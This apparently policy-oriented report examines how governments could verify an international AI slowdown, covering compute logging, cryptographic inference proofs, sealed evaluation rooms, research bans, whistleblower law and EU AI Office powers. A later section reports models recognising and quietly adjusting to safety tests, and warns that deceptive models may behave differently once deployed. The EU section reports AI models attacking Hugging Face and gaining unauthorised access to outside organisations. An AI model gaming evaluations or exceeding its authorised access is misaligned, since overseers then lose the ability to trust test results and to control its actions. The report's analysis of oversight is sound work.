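The boundary between training and inference has also become less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, which is inference, and developers adjust its weights according to how well it did. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, says this stage now generally uses more computing power than the first stage of training. Reflection AI's model Beam, for example, spent less than four weeks in its first stage on 6,144 chips, then four weeks in reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips of the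 same type, making more than 100 million attempts. A monitored site could run such attempts as ordinary inference and send the results to a hidden site that adjusted the weights. An inference-only rule would therefore have to cover how a model's output is used as well as what the monitored chips do. Even then, a data centre could pass every test for hidden training while its approved models helped to design the next generation.

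*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a way to slow AI development while allowing some training. Each company would log all its computing work, including the chip-hours, the user and, depending on the type of work, the model and data. It would then classify the work by whether it could make AI more capable and publish each category's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check these figures. In one example, research that improves capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%.

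Dean and Larsen say that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that additional measures could reduce the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to show a fall from 66% to 20%, but not to enforce a low limit on individual training runs. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 6% is 6,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in about five days if each ran at 40% of its maximum speed.

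The classification would also be open to dispute. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capabilities research crisply, and safety research often improves capabilities too. As one safeguard, the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the supposedly harmless category, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. If a tenth of the category's computing had been misclassified, the chance that the sample would include no misclassified project is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. That helps only if outsiders can recognise a misclassified project from the company's own description.

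Neither kind of checking is ready for use between rivals. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a non-specialist, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites confirming that they stayed off. Better tools would let governments turn the data centres back on for permitted work. How much a pause would disrupt that work therefore depends partly on how advanced the tools are when it begins.

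AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and data on how the chips are being used. This would be far more intrusive than a tap that sends out short codes, but it would also help inspectors learn things a tap cannot reveal, such as why a team ran an experiment. However, the inspectors would rely partly on systems that the company operates. The company could write false logs, although cryptographic commitments could stop it from changing them later.

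## Can a country prove compliance without revealing its secrets?

The evidence that would best convince a rival often contains the secrets a country most wants to keep. To prove that a data centre used an approved model to answer a question, its operator could give foreign inspectors the question, the answer, the software and the model's weights. The inspectors could repeat the computation, but they would also have a working copy of the model.

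Companies would want to keep their weights and research methods secret, and customers would want to keep their conversations private. Governments would worry about exposing military and intelligence work, and a government that was behind might want to hide that, as Khrushchev did. The United States has most of the leading models, so it probably has the most research to lose, while European governments might worry more about their citizens' personal data. Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the inspecting government and all its companies work together to steal the other side's weights, code and training data.

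### Why short secrets are harder to protect

Suppose an inspector's machine inside a data centre can secretly send out one kilobit (1,000 bits) a second. Leaking a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years, because the model fills a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Leaking a page that describes a new training method would take 24 seconds, because the page has about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits.

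The thief could shorten this time by compressing the weights. Brown and colleagues (2026) shrank models' weights sixteenfold with little loss of ability after some retraining. That much compression would reduce the 250 years to 16.

Cankaya considers it much easier to keep hidden signals below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. Such a limit would protect a model's weights, but not an idea or a single military question. Cankaya thinks a leak of even a few bits could matter in a machine that the verifier controls.

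A limit on outgoing data also works only where little data has to leave. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues point out that inference servers now produce about a terabyte of text a day, so a thief could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies. Replay would help to expose this, because a reply that carries stolen weights looks extremely suspicious to a checker who knows the random seed used to sample the model's words. Some verification could therefore make a company's secrets safer.

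### What a secure chip can prove

Some AI chips have a secure mode that encrypts the data they process and signs a statement identifying the software that is running, a process called attestation. Anthropic describes using such tools to make data readable only inside servers that have been shown to be trustworthy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other claims that a verifier might confirm without seeing a model's details, such as the result of a safety test or the total compute used in training. According to the paper, using secure chips for this still requires research.

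In attestation, a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement of what it ran. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) explains that anyone who accepts the signature has to trust the manufacturer's master keys, its software and the chip's resistance to attack. China could suspect NVIDIA of helping an American data centre sign false statements, and the United States could suspect Huawei of the same. Even if the statement is true, it covers only that chip and does not rule out forbidden work on another.

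Taking the chip apart would not reliably show whether someone had tampered with it. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon. The layout stayed the same, and the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues found no single way of checking a chip that gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but Cankaya says they have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

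A proposal called FlexHEG would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that certifies the chip's work. The second processor's design would be public, and both sides could inspect the factory. FlexHEG seems to have made little progress since the first papers. Cankaya recommends giving up on shared chips for now and using systems in which each side relies only on its own chips.

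### Three ways to examine the evidence

In Cankaya's design, network taps send the verifier only short codes, while the data centre keeps the records they represent. The secrets are most at risk later, when someone has to check a record against its code. There are three main ways to make that check.

| Method | What the verifier learns | What could leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on a machine the verifier trusts | Which program and model produced the recorded output | Anything the machine reads, including code and conversations | About 1% of the data centre's computing power or less, plus heavy physical security |
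| Replay on a machine the prover trusts | Whether a computation of limited size explains the recorded output | Little beyond the sizes of the inputs and outputs | Similar computing power, plus any work needed to keep each computation small |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether a committed model produced the recorded output | In most systems, the model's general design | Dozens of times the original computation or more, for each proof |

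The first method gives the verifier the most information. The verifier's machine can examine the program, check the model against an approved list and search the output for banned uses. But the prover must let a rival's machine read all of this, including the short secrets that are hardest to contain.

Using the prover's own machine removes most of that risk, but then the verifier cannot see which program is running. Reuter and colleagues (2026) suggest keeping each computation too small for training. The two sides would first freeze a copy of an approved model and its software. The data centre would then divide its traffic into pairs of an input and the output it produced. The agreement would cap the size of each input and output, and the compute used to turn one into the other. The verifier would pick pairs at random, and the prover's machine would have to reproduce each output within those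 limits.

An ordinary answer is well within the limit, since even a million-token input takes up only about 2 megabytes. Training on a trillion tokens, which is little by modern standards, would need a million times as much input and correspondingly more compute. Splitting the run into steps no bigger than an ordinary answer would not get around the limit, because each step starts from the weights and working data that the previous step produced. For a very large model, these come to 10–20 terabytes, at least 5 million times the 2-megabyte input. They are not in the frozen copy, so they would count as input and far exceed the limit.

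The idea is new, and a prover could try to cheat by shrinking the data that passes between steps. The verifier would also need to know that the prover's machine starts from the frozen copy each time and keeps nothing from earlier computations. Because the verifier never reads the output, it cannot tell whether someone used an approved model to commit fraud.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular answer came from an approved model, without any inspector's machine reading the model's weights. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to those weights. It then expresses the model's computation as a huge set of equations and proves that the committed weights satisfy them.

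Checking every equation would take as long as repeating the computation, so the verifier checks the proof at random points. The company encodes its numbers as a curve defined by a polynomial (a sum of powers of *x*). Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 or less agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the verifier picks a point at random from about 2⁶⁴, the chance that a false curve matches the true one at that point is at most 1,000 ÷ 2⁶⁴, or about one in 18 million billion. The company mixes random numbers into the calculation to keep the real ones hidden.

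Real systems combine many such checks, which adds a lot of computation. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best proofs were thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. In one researcher's test on very small models, proving a single output token took over a million times as long as the original computation, partly because the proof reproduced the chip's exact rounding. A version that used whole numbers was about ten times faster.

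The researcher argued that even this was practical. A data centre that used 0.1% of its computing power for proofs could still prove one token in a billion, chosen at random. A cheater could expect to produce about a billion false tokens before getting caught, enough to smuggle out a few gigabytes.

In the same discussion, a commenter reported that, according to specialists, a proof would have to cover every token the model had read, which could multiply the computation needed by about 10,000. The researcher replied that the proof could cover a single step if the company also committed to the model's working memory. But the original estimate had missed that a cheat could hide data in that memory too, which grows by about 30 kilobytes per step in a large model. Correcting this raised the amount a cheat could smuggle out from gigabytes to tens of terabytes. That is enough for a few dozen full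 updates to a trillion-weight model, while training normally takes many thousands.

### FlashProve and its rivals

In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference across the test runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

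Anthropic says such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the uses Anthropic lists include confirming that hardware is serving inference and that a company serves only approved models. Companies also have their own reasons to develop the technique. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that it could reveal tampering by insiders and show auditors that the model in use is the one they tested.

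The prototype is far from what a treaty would need. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, and the test used a version of the model with each weight rounded to 4 bits. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that, by default, a proof covers only the next token to which the model assigns the highest probability. An optional mode checks every token of a reply but applies a looser standard.

FlashProve also replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In two sets of text, that version's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Song objects that an honest company running its normal software would therefore sometimes fail to produce a proof. Each failure would also reveal something about the hidden calculation. The company could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to its customers, but would have to accept any loss of quality.

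Song's own system requires no changes to the company's software. It checks random pieces of the computation, allowing for rounding errors. At the default settings, a company could do almost half the computation wrongly and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would take about 6.6 times the resources per proof. Customers who want to know whether they got the model they paid for may find the default settings adequate, but a treaty would need stricter checks.

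Solberg's system, Sable, can prove a whole reply, including the random choices between words, for inputs of up to 16,384 tokens. Proving a sequence of tokens takes 41 to 50 times as long as running it through Sable's own software, though FlashProve's figure uses a different baseline. Each proof reveals a little about the calculation, so the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 of them. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

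Software bugs could also let a false proof pass. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to prove that its protocol is sound. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. Even a perfect proof that a model gave one answer would not show what else the chips were doing, so the verifier would still need taps or some other record of all their work.

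### Why a few proofs may be enough

The number of proofs a verifier needs does not depend on the size of the data centre. If *n* randomly chosen requests all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that the share of requests that break the rules is below about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 0.1% for 3,000 proofs.

Cankaya applies this to an older system, zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds of GPU time to prove one request to a model with 13 billion weights. In the example, 200,000 GPUs answer 17 billion requests a day. If the operator used 100 of those GPUs, or 0.05%, to make proofs, it could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all the proofs passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

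With FlashProve, one H100 can prove a batch of 24 requests in under four minutes, or about 9,000 requests a day. Two could therefore replace the 100 GPUs in Cankaya's example, if the requests were short enough.

Whether 0.028% is low enough depends on the rule. If that share of computing power escaped detection, it would equal 56 GPUs. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 56 H100s would need about 17 months to perform 10²⁴ operations, so large training runs would be impractical. But 0.028% of 17 billion daily requests is almost 5 million, so sampling would still be weak at detecting banned uses.

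### Cankaya's sealed evaluation room

Cankaya proposes replaying the samples in a sealed room inside the data centre until zero-knowledge proofs mature. The room would hold at least three small computer clusters with no outside network connection, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each would use different hardware and software so that one flaw could not compromise them all.

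The verifier would send its chosen codes in through a one-way optical link, and the prover would supply the matching records. Every cluster would receive identical copies through glass splitters, which contain no electronics, so both sides could inspect them under a microscope. Each cluster would rebuild the records, repeat the computation and check the result against the rules.

A frontier model needs powerful chips, which are too complex for anyone to trust fully. Each side would therefore use a small, simple computer to supervise a powerful one. The simple computer would pass on the inputs but withhold the prover's declared answer. The powerful computer could not fake a match without that answer, so it would have to do the calculation.

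No message would leave the room unless the clusters agreed on it, and any disagreement would start an investigation. If the clusters found no violation, the verifier might get back only the codes it had sent in. The prover's equipment would retransmit the message to remove any signal hidden in its timing or light, and both sides would get a copy to confirm that nobody had changed it. A machine could still leak one bit by deliberately causing a fault, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

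Nuclear arms control provides a precedent. A system called CIVET analyses radiation readings from a warhead and gives inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. But it performs one fixed task on simple hardware, whereas an AI evaluation room would have to run large models and new screening software.

Cankaya's plan also assumes constant guarding, clusters that do not share a flaw and a third party acceptable to both governments. It is still an open question how to install the equipment securely, or even supply it with power. If AI inspectors search the records for banned uses, text in those records might trick them into approving a violation.

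Other designs share some of these assumptions. A 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues proposes a "digital perimeter" that would record commitments to the traffic entering and leaving a cluster. Tlaie Boria (2026) describes a separate facility where the prover would repeat selected computations on chips in secure mode, with controls on what could leave. This could keep the data private, but the verifier would again have to trust the chips' manufacturer.

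### Would the law allow it?

Existing laws restrict much of this access, although most contain exceptions that a treaty could use.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation covers conversations that identify a person. Replaying one would count as processing personal data even if nobody read it, so the operator would need a legal basis and could use no more data than necessary. Under Article 48, a foreign authority's demand for such data generally has no force unless it rests on an international agreement. A verification treaty could meet that condition, but it would also have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice blocked a draft agreement to share airline passengers' data with Canada because parts of it were incompatible with the Charter.

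Trade secrets are probably a smaller obstacle in Europe. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows laws that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities, though a treaty would have to establish that a rival country's inspectors count as public authorities. Member states can still refuse to supply information if they consider its disclosure contrary to their essential security interests.

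China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval, though officials can consider foreign requests for data under a treaty. The state-secrets law may matter more, because it covers some scientific and technological information and gives officials wide discretion over what to classify. Organisations can share secrets with foreign partners if they have approval and a confidentiality agreement. Beijing could therefore authorise inspections under these laws or use them to refuse.

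In the United States, access to classified information normally requires a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know. A Chinese inspector could not get a clearance, so the US government would have to authorise any disclosure separately. Export rules are another obstacle, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it to that person's country.

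Congress might demand conditions like those in the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. That law requires a warrant if a site's owner refuses entry, and it lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention does not allow such refusals. The Senate also insisted that no chemical samples leave the country for analysis. Cankaya's room could satisfy a similar condition, since the records would stay in the data centre. But a presidential right of refusal could keep inspectors out of the military data centres that China would most want to check.

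A country could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had complied without handing over the underlying data, but the fact it proved might itself be secret. For example, an intelligence agency that proved it had stayed under a compute limit would reveal that it had an AI project and roughly how large the project could be.

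## Can rules on research, safety testing and military use be checked?

A fixed limit on training compute would allow more capable models each year, even if inspectors could count every chip and check every computation, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A lasting agreement would probably also need rules on research, and perhaps on what finished models can do and how armies use them, which are harder to check than the number of chips.

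### How fast a compute limit loosens

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because models trained with that much compute are dangerous. If the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold each year, then:

**compute needed after *t* years = 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ**

After four years, the compute needed falls by a factor of 81, so a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would produce an equally dangerous model without breaking any rule. A site with 1,000 H100s, too small for satellites to find reliably, would have needed eight years for the original run but could finish the later one in five weeks.

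Negotiators could compensate by lowering the limit every year, but not for long. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' treaty would have to fall to about 10²² after four years, and a single H100 can perform that many operations in about a year.

Scher and Thiergart take the threefold rate from a 2024 estimate. The true rate may be much higher. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

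| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | 6.6 years |
| 3× | 4.2 years |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2 years |
| 50× (high end) | 14 months |

The interval is wide because developers often keep their training compute secret and models master most benchmarks too quickly for anyone to track a long-term trend. Published estimates for the first stage of training range from 1.1× to 300× a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given capability, and its headline figure is above Epoch AI's whole interval.

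Running a model is also getting cheaper, which matters if hidden chips are running AI systems that do research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the improvement at about 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. It pools four estimates, giving most weight to one based on the cost of running models.

Some evidence suggests that small projects benefit less from new algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains depend heavily on scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of progress might improve efficiency by only a factor of 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field as a whole. If that pattern holds, a strict compute limit would also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusions about frontier models extrapolate by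 a factor of 100,000. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better data, including data written by stronger models, and small projects could use such data too.

### Checking researchers and their work

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with the research ban in the treaty that Scher and his colleagues drafted. It leaves open which research to ban and lists 28 methods, a few of which prevent violations rather than detect them.

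Much of the relevant research needs very little hardware. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team trying to advance frontier AI eventually needs more chips. It also needs people with rare skills, and Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people would be worth monitoring. His speculative estimate is that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

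| Method | How it would work | Scher's judgement | Main cost to privacy or free inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking key researchers | Intelligence agencies follow hiring, chip rentals and communications | Well established; with whistleblowers, probably the best way to find secret projects | Surveillance of many people who have done nothing wrong |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report secret projects through protected channels, perhaps for a reward | Well established and easy to start | Small |
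| Interviews | Inspectors question researchers and officials, perhaps with the host country overseeing | Easy to start, with a precedent in chemical inspections | Questions may stray into lawful work |
| Review of training code | Software checks training on monitored chips for new methods | Especially valuable, but cannot reach secret data centres | Exposure of company code; delays to lawful research |
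| Screening of AI use | Software reads prompts and answers for signs of forbidden research | Among the best methods for declared companies, but needs to cover nearly all relevant chips | Automated reading of private conversations |

Code review could expose secret research when a team tries to use its results at scale. A team might invent a better training method on eight chips and then need 10,000 to use it. If nearly all large clusters are monitored, the team would have to rent a monitored one, where the review would reveal the undeclared method. A government with its own hidden cluster would avoid this check. The reviewing software could also be fooled, and inspectors would need proof that it had examined all the code.

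AI companies already scan conversations for banned uses, so adding AI research to the list would be fairly simple. Scher thinks the difficult part is proving to outsiders that the scan covers everything.

Scher has less faith in some other methods. Having employees sign statements that no forbidden research is under way would be cheap but ineffective against a competent adversary. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, although he thinks a weak signal could still prompt an investigation.

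Registering research plans in advance and submitting results for review before publication, two methods not in the table, would probably burden free inquiry the most. Registration would make it harder to pass off a violation as an accident. But the results of research are hard to predict, so a cautious reviewer might block much harmless work. There is a precedent in American law, which treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment someone creates them, but algorithms have far more peaceful uses than bomb designs do.

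Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A government could, for example, search a critic's computers on the pretext of looking for forbidden code. The safeguards he suggests include requiring a warrant from an international judge whom the host country has accepted, and using software that reports only apparent violations and keeps everything else from human inspectors.

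All the methods that rely on people will weaken as AI takes over research. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter that, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), claimed their companies were close to fully automating AI research. Once research is automated, Scher points out, a secret project needs only chips and a capable model, and there are fewer people to interview. However, monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

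### Whistleblowers in three legal systems

If 200 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. The real chances would be lower if the project chose its staff for loyalty, and they also depend heavily on what happens to people who report it.

The United States has no general law that protects whistleblowers in private companies. Its best-known whistleblower scheme covers securities fraud and pays informants 10–30% of the money the government collects. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher considers it a direct model for an AI treaty. A 2025 California law protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. Neither the securities scheme nor the California law would protect someone who gave classified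 information to a foreign inspector, which could be a crime.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act. It leaves national security to the member states, so it would offer little protection to someone exposing a military project. It would also protect people who report breaches of a treaty's research ban only if the ban became part of the law the directive covers.

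China encourages people to report some offences to its own authorities but has no comprehensive whistleblower law. Giving state secrets to a foreign organisation can be punished with life imprisonment or, in the most serious cases, death. An engineer who told a foreign organisation about a secret Chinese state project would therefore take a far greater risk than a European who reported a company to a regulator.

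A treaty could require each country to let employees report to the inspectorate legally, but employees would also have to trust that they could do so safely. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. He also wants leaders to declare publicly that taking part in forbidden research is a serious offence even under orders, and cites a CIA director who in 1973 ordered staff to report any activity outside the agency's charter. Even with these measures, a lack of reports from inside China would reassure Washington less than a lack of reports from inside an American company would reassure Beijing.

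### Publish the research or lock it up?

An agreement could let everyone see what researchers do instead of policing them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares a halt to research with three ways of continuing it under inspection. It gives very rough guesses, made by people who say they are not security experts, of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each option.

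| Approach | Who sees the research | Share of algorithms that leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everything is public | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at secure sites, who may come and go; others get redacted reports | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send messages out | About 14% |

If these shares apply to orders of magnitude, a tenfold improvement at declared laboratories would lead to about a 4.7-fold improvement at a hidden project under full transparency and a 1.4-fold improvement under the strictest regime.

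The AI Futures Project accepts the larger leak because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. Rival companies, academics and foreign governments could all search the logs, and a cheat would struggle to predict what so many people would look for. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of the testing organisation METR, argues that full openness would make most rules almost trivial to check. For METR's recent report on risks at AI companies, the companies answered a prepared questionnaire and could redact what they had shared. A friend of the author compared this to inspecting a building's security without seeing the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door. The author admits that full openness would wipe out very valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China.

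Model weights would stay secret even under full transparency. The plan limits the data leaving a research site to about a megabyte a second. That limit is weak by itself, because a one-terabyte model could get out in 12 days. But the public would receive a copy of all outgoing data, so a thief would also have to disguise the weights.

In an online discussion of the plan with the AI Futures Project, critics objected that publication might spread an algorithm efficient enough to make dangerous AI on modest hardware. One wanted to confine advanced knowledge to vetted researchers and place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. But if researchers there discovered such an algorithm, both governments would know it, and each could run it in secret. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

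Even with openness, governments would have to decide what to forbid. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing but gives them no procedure for deciding how to respond to what they see. Another critic imagined a regulator of 200 people spending months on a suspicious training method while other companies copied it.

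The choice between publishing AI research and keeping it secret depends on how many chips inspectors have failed to find. If they have found nearly all of them, a leaked algorithm does limited damage, and openness makes the declared laboratories much easier to check. If a rival might have a large hidden cluster, publishing would give that rival better methods to run on it, so secrecy looks more attractive despite the extra policing.

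### What would a foreign safety certificate prove?

If Chinese testers certified that a model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, the United States would have to decide whether to believe them.

American inspectors would need to know that the tested model is the one in use. A cryptographic commitment to the weights, made at the time of the test, would let them check this later by replaying a sample of the model's answers. Any further training would change the weights and void the test certificate. New software tools can make a model more capable without changing its weights, so the certificate would have to cover the tools too.

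The two governments would have to agree on the test but keep the questions from the developer, who could otherwise train the model on the answers. The most revealing questions about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge that neither government wants to give the other. Cankaya's sealed room might be able to hold both the secret model and the secret test.

A fair result also requires testers to make an honest effort to draw out what the model can do. Scores depend on the instructions, tools and any extra training they provide, and a government that wants its model to pass has a reason not to try very hard. The other side's experts would therefore want to do this work themselves, and they would need permission to retrain a rival's model under guard. Even their best effort could not prove that the model lacked an ability because, as Scher notes, it is not currently feasible to put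 an upper limit on what a model can do.

Finally, the governments would have to agree on what counts as passing a safety test. They might agree on a model's score and still disagree about whether a model that helps an amateur in one attempt out of fifty is safe to release.

Friendly countries have started on the easier parts. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its Australian counterpart agreed to work together on good testing practice and to share research findings, and a joint statement with Germany followed in June. These partners have little reason to suspect each other of rigging a test.

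A newer problem for certificates is that models often recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Earlier AISI testing, described in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Evaluation Awareness*, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

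Recognising a test matters mainly if it changes how a model behaves. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception might appear harmless in a test and act differently once in use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a blog post, reports that Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The post complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

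For a treaty, this makes a failed test more informative than a passed one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests that it thinks the situation is simulated. A model that behaves well under the same conditions might be doing so only because it thinks it is being tested. A certification requirement could still block models that fail, but a government would be unwise to treat a pass as proof of safety. It could make the certificate temporary and require the developer to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use.

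### Why weapons are harder than data centres

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute but could after five years of serious effort. It rates the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years. Detailed rules on how mobile devices behave are the hardest to verify.

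A rule that drones may not choose their own targets would be hard to verify. Inspectors could examine a drone's software in the morning, and its owner could load a different version that afternoon without changing how the drone looks. Taps and cameras can watch a data centre continuously because it stays in one place, but a monitor that reported from a drone in wartime might give away the drone's position.

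Armies do not want rivals to examine their weapons. An inspector who learned how a drone's software recognises tanks would also learn how to hide tanks from it. Managed access, which lets chemical plants cover up equipment unrelated to an inspection, would not help much, because inspectors would need to examine the software the army wants to keep secret.

Human control, the subject of the November 2026 Trump–Xi statement, is particularly hard to verify. A government could produce logs showing that an officer approved every strike, but it could have forged them. Even genuine logs might show an officer approving each target within a second, and the two sides would have to decide whether that counted as control.

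Inspectors could count drones or launchers, as they once counted missiles. They could also check the data centres where armies train their largest models, if governments let monitoring equipment inside. Inspectors would learn little from either check about a small model that guides a single drone, because training it may take too little compute to reach any limit in the treaty.

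## What can regulators in the United States, the EU and China already check?

An international inspectorate would probably get much of its first evidence from national regulators, who already collect information about the leading developers. The European Union can demand documents and access to models. The US government mostly has to ask developers for information, although California requires reports and other states soon will. Chinese regulators examine AI services before the public can use them, but mainly to control their content.

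### The European Union: powers over any model on its market

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. Any company that puts one on the EU market must keep technical documentation, including how much compute it used for training, and publish a summary of its training data.

Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses this risk. 100,000 H100s could do that much computation in about three days. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission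 can apply the stricter duties to smaller models that do pose it.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, makes these duties more specific. For example, companies that sign its safety chapter agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days. Companies that do not sign have to show that they comply in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese company was among the first signatories.

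The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can first demand information. If the answers are insufficient, or an official panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and request access to the source code. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) adds that the office can require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

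The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for the makers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, received a request, according to a Chinese legal analysis, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

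The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned two incidents from the summer, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

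The AI Office is already a foreign inspector with legal powers over American companies, which makes it the closest existing precedent for the arrangements treaty designers want. But those powers depend on the companies' wish to sell in Europe, and a company that left the European market could escape most of them. Military laboratories were never subject to them, because the act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

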